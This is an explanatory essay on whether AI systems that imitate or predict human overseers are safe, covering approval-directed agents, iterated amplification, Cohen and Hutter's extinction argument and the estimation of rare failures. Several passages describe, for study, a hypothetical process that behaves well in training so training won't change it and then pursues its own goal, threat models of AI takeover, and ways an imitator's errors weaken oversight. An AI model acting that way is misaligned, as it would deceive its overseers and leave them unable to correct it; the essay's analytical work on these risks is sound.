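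Michael Cohen replied to this example in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion he started. He accepted that a poor predictor could fail in this way, but argued that a good one would learn every human skill it is able to learn. His argument doesn't cover the skills it can't learn. Failing at those is harmless when it only means dropping blocks, but it would be dangerous in an automatic pilot that could match its demonstrator only in her rare crashes.

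*Approval directed agents*, also by Christiano, describes an AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it for a few hours, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't do the rating himself, so he can oversee many such agents at once. Researchers have found this kind of considered judgement the hardest to collect data on.

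Arthur also has to predict how strongly Hugh objects to a bad outcome. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995 and still rates driving onto a collapsing bridge 0, the detour has an expected rating just above 0.995, so Arthur takes it. If Arthur correctly predicted which action Hugh would prefer but underestimated how strongly Hugh objects to a collapse, he would still drive across.

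Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating also favours actions that the predictor overrates. If Hugh would rate each of 1,000 actions 0.5, and Arthur's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will be about 0.82. Arthur would think he had found an excellent action when it was no better than the others. However, Christiano expects many mistakes in this design to be mild. For example, if Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would become careless too, but he wouldn't work against Hugh.

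Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks that are too big for one person to judge, such as designing a transit system. It works as follows:

1. A person answers some questions by splitting them into smaller ones, which she puts to an AI. The developers record how she splits each question and combines the answers.
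2. They train a second model, the human predictor, to make the same decisions.
3. The predictor takes her place and answers many more questions with the AI's help.
4. The developers train the AI to give those answers directly, and repeat the process with the improved AI.

If this works, the AI ends up approximating a very large team of copies of her. The predictor has to learn only how she splits questions and combines answers, which takes less data than learning whole tasks. On five computational puzzles, the method needed tens of thousands of examples, compared with tens of millions for ordinary training. But the experiments used a hand-written program in place of the person, so they don't show how well a model can predict a real person.

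The predictor's errors could add up across the team. If each question splits into five and this happens at six levels, one answer depends on 19,531 questions. A mistake that the predictor makes once in 10,000 questions would occur about twice per answer. A colleague in a human team might notice the mistake, but these colleagues are copies of the same model and may all miss it. The predictor also has to handle answers from an AI that keeps changing, so Christiano and colleagues update it throughout training.

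### The argument from human history

Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator would not cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity. This argument doesn't require an accurate copy of any one person. They add that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had that control. They also answer six published arguments to the contrary, most of which suppose that a goal-seeking process inside the imitator takes over its behaviour.

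Two of the arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI. In 2023 he wrote that if you can simulate a human reasoning about means and ends, "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". The worry is that this planning ability would start to pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a goal and a list of possible actions, and that it produces only a plan. Simulating someone who is planning to buy computer parts by email doesn't send any emails.

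Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a very good predictor must decide what to think about, and that the part making those decisions might seek control over the world to improve the predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would only have observed its choices affecting the computation it belongs to. The simplest explanation of those observations is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to plan beyond the computation.

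David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, was more worried that a model might learn the wrong kind of planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), he pointed out that a model trained on human decisions should learn something like the process that produced them, including planning, but might not learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, while the model learns to plan without any time limit. Krueger listed reasons why this might be harmless and said he was very uncertain how much it mattered.

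Cohen replied in *Just Imitate Humans?* that the data would quickly rule out such a planner, because it would predict that people try to take over the world, and they don't. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. A neural network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the limits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between. Developers could reduce that risk by not letting the system act until training had finished, but they would still have to hope that the limits it had learned also applied in situations unlike the training data.

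Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a process that predicts people well during training only so that training won't change it, and pursues its own goal afterwards. They wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter adapted the argument to imitation. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would contribute nothing to the predictions. Another part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, and the process would only approve the result, which a constant "yes" could do as well. Training should therefore gradually remove the process. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

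The other two arguments are stranger:

- Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that comes to believe it is in a story about a superintelligence taking over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would contain only a fictional plan.
- Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that its data come from alien beings, who will later insert a harmful "mistake". Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis without the beings would be simpler and fit the data equally well.

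When the paper appeared on an online forum, a commenter named Matthew agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but raised a different objection. He pointed out that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what a person, or a good imitation of one, would do with that ability. Another commenter replied that most people stop wanting more power at some point, and that a good imitator would too. Matthew doubted this, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent.

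Matthew's objection undermines the first half of the argument more than the second. We know little about how people would behave with unlimited power, but very few would probably choose human extinction. It is harder to rule out that an imitator would become a tyrant. The risk also depends on whom the system imitates. Another commenter, Geoffrey, noted that some extremists want most of humanity dead.

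### Whether the person herself would be safe

Even perfect predictions might not make an AI that imitates people safe, because people can behave badly in unfamiliar circumstances. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai compares human values to machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. AI could give people so much power so quickly that their values stop applying or start giving nearly random answers. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, of a kind that even someone who has been honest all her life has never had to resist.

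An imitator's own situation would be strange too. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested running many imitations of people, at much faster than human speed, to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Dai asked what would happen if the imitations realised what they were, and whether those managing other imitations might develop ambitions to take over the world. In Cohen's design, the system would ask the real people what to do when it was uncertain, and he doubted that imitations of well-adjusted people would kill everyone. No experiment has put a person in that position, so there is no human behaviour to compare the imitation with.

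Dai also doubted that safe imitations could be built before a dangerous AI. He built on Yudkowsky's earlier point about the difficulty of perfect imitation, arguing that imitating people safely takes much more data about them than building a dangerous AI, which might need to know little more than that people would oppose its plans. Cohen answered that taking over the world would also require a good model of how people think strategically. He added that moderate errors about human values wouldn't be fatal, because treating a person as indifferent to human life would be an extreme error.

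The chess results give Dai's side some support, because building a system that beats people was clearly easier than building one that plays like them. Engines outplay every human, but models still fail to predict more than 40% of ordinary players' moves. Noise accounts for some of those errors.

### What the errors would do to an overseer

Predictions for an individual tend to drift towards the average person. In the 19 digital-twin studies, predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers and about 0.6 of their spread. If 60% of the variance in people's deviations is stable, as in the related Twin-2K-500 survey, the share of a person's lasting difference that the predictions preserve is on average

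$$\frac{rs}{R} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.6} = 0.2$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $s$ the relative spread and $R$ the stable share. An overseer who is usually 20 points more cautious than average would therefore appear only about 4 points more cautious.

Better data could help a model capture more of what distinguishes one person from others. The models of chess players and phone users improved when they had long records of the same person doing the same kind of thing. Cohen's design in *Just Imitate Humans?* labels each action with the household it came from, so that the operators can choose whom to imitate. If they collect data only from people they trust, predictions that drift to the average will still reflect a trustworthy group, although they will lose whatever made one member better than the rest.

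Predictions also vary too little from person to person, which makes them hard to use for a panel of overseers, because the person who should object may sound like everybody else. In the Supreme Court cases, models given a profile of each justice still got most dissents wrong. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with simulated teams in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams broadly agreed with the experts, but their behaviour didn't change significantly even when the players were supposed to be pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Newer models may do better, but a panel that can't represent a pacifist's objection could approve an attack unanimously, which would make the decision look better supported than it was.

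A model that expects people to be too rational can misjudge what an overseer would refuse. An overseer might reject a plan with a large expected profit because it has a 1% chance of ruining his company, but a model that expects him to maximise expected profit would predict that he approves. GPT-4o made a similar error with gambles, and most digital twins accepted a risky vaccine that many people refuse. Some of these refusals are mistakes, but an AI that corrects them without asking is making the decision in the person's place.

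The same error is also a mild case of what Krueger worries about, since the models replaced human choices with more optimal ones. But most of these models had been trained as assistants, which makes models slightly worse at predicting people. Their errors are therefore weak evidence about a system trained only to imitate.

Predictions are least reliable in new situations, where an overseer is most needed. An AI that handles routine payments needs little supervision until it encounters a kind of fraud that nobody has seen before, which won't appear in its record of decisions by the person it imitates. A bigger record wouldn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

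Christiano suggests in *Approval directed agents* that Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him when the stakes are high, even if Arthur correctly predicts his answer. Arthur will then also sometimes ask when he wrongly believes he knows what Hugh wants. This is probably the most useful protection against errors in new situations, but it takes Hugh's time. Dai's concern also still applies, because Hugh may judge badly when the situation is new to him too.

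Because of noise, there may also be no single action that counts as copying someone correctly. Suppose a manager refuses a type of risky request nine times out of ten and approves it when she is tired. If her copies vary as she does, someone who puts the request to ten of them independently has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. A copy that always gives her most common answer would refuse every time, which is safer here. But if she refused only four times out of ten, that copy would never refuse. Predicting an average rating, as Arthur does, avoids some of this variation, though the developers still have to decide whether a tired judgement should count as much as a careful one.

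### Whether average behaviour is safe enough

None of these errors has to be disastrous if safety requires only that catastrophic acts stay very improbable. Hardly anyone would release a deadly virus, so an imitator that acted like an average person instead of its overseer would probably not release one either. Reduced variation could even help, because the imitator would underrepresent would-be murderers as well as dissenters. Cohen and Hutter's argument is strongest when read this way, since the imitator then has to be right only about something on which nearly everyone agrees.

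The average may also be the best evidence available about such acts. One woman's record can't show how often she would do something she has never done, but records of millions of people give some idea. Researchers have found mostly bland mistakes in digital twins, such as being too trusting or too accurate. That is mildly reassuring, although the researchers asked survey questions, which gave the twins no chance to do serious harm.

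A harmful act that few people would commit may still be too likely in an AI that imitates people. If one person in 100,000 would poison a reservoir given the chance, a system that imitates a randomly chosen person each time would do it about once in 100,000 chances. Always choosing the most common action would avoid this, but would also rule out the occasional brave refusal. One model may also make decisions in millions of places, so a flaw that would affect one office if a human employee had it could affect all of those places at once.

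Common accuracy scores barely reflect these errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that training minimises the average error, so a model can still produce very bad outputs on a few rare inputs. Ordinary testing can easily miss them too. If a system makes 10,000 test decisions without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion decisions would include 300,000 catastrophes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once many people use a model.

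Larger samples help only up to a point. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>, because in either case the event almost never appears in the sample. Over a trillion decisions, the first would lead to about 100 bad events and the second almost certainly to none.

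Researchers can estimate the risk of rare failures by extrapolating from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to produce a harmful response. The highest probability rose predictably as more queries were tried, so the researchers could forecast failures, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A similar test of an imitator would be much more informative about catastrophes than its average accuracy, but it would work only for behaviour that the testers had thought to look for and situations similar enough to the ones they tried.

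### Systems that don't only imitate

Cohen and Hutter's argument, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, covers only systems trained to imitate. By contrast, they consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, and are trained to be as competent as possible, a serious extinction risk. They want regulators to restrict these agents without heavily burdening systems that imitate.

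Developers train today's leading language models to predict human text, then train them further with reinforcement learning. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano described imitation as a common method in machine learning and reinforcement learning as the main exception. He thought the difficulty with scaling up imitation was that it might stop working, and developers would then replace it or add to it. Language model developers have since added to it on a large scale. Training on human text may still make catastrophic behaviour less likely, but Cohen and Hutter's reason for confidence no longer applies, because reinforcement learning can reward actions that no person would take.

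Proposals that begin with a predicted person can also end up relying on an optimiser. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano's fallback when exact copying is impossible is to have the AI maximise a measure such as a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also expected that many important uses of iterated amplification would involve learning a reward from the person and her AI helpers, then training the final system to maximise it. That system would be rewarded for finding actions that the predicted person wrongly approves of.
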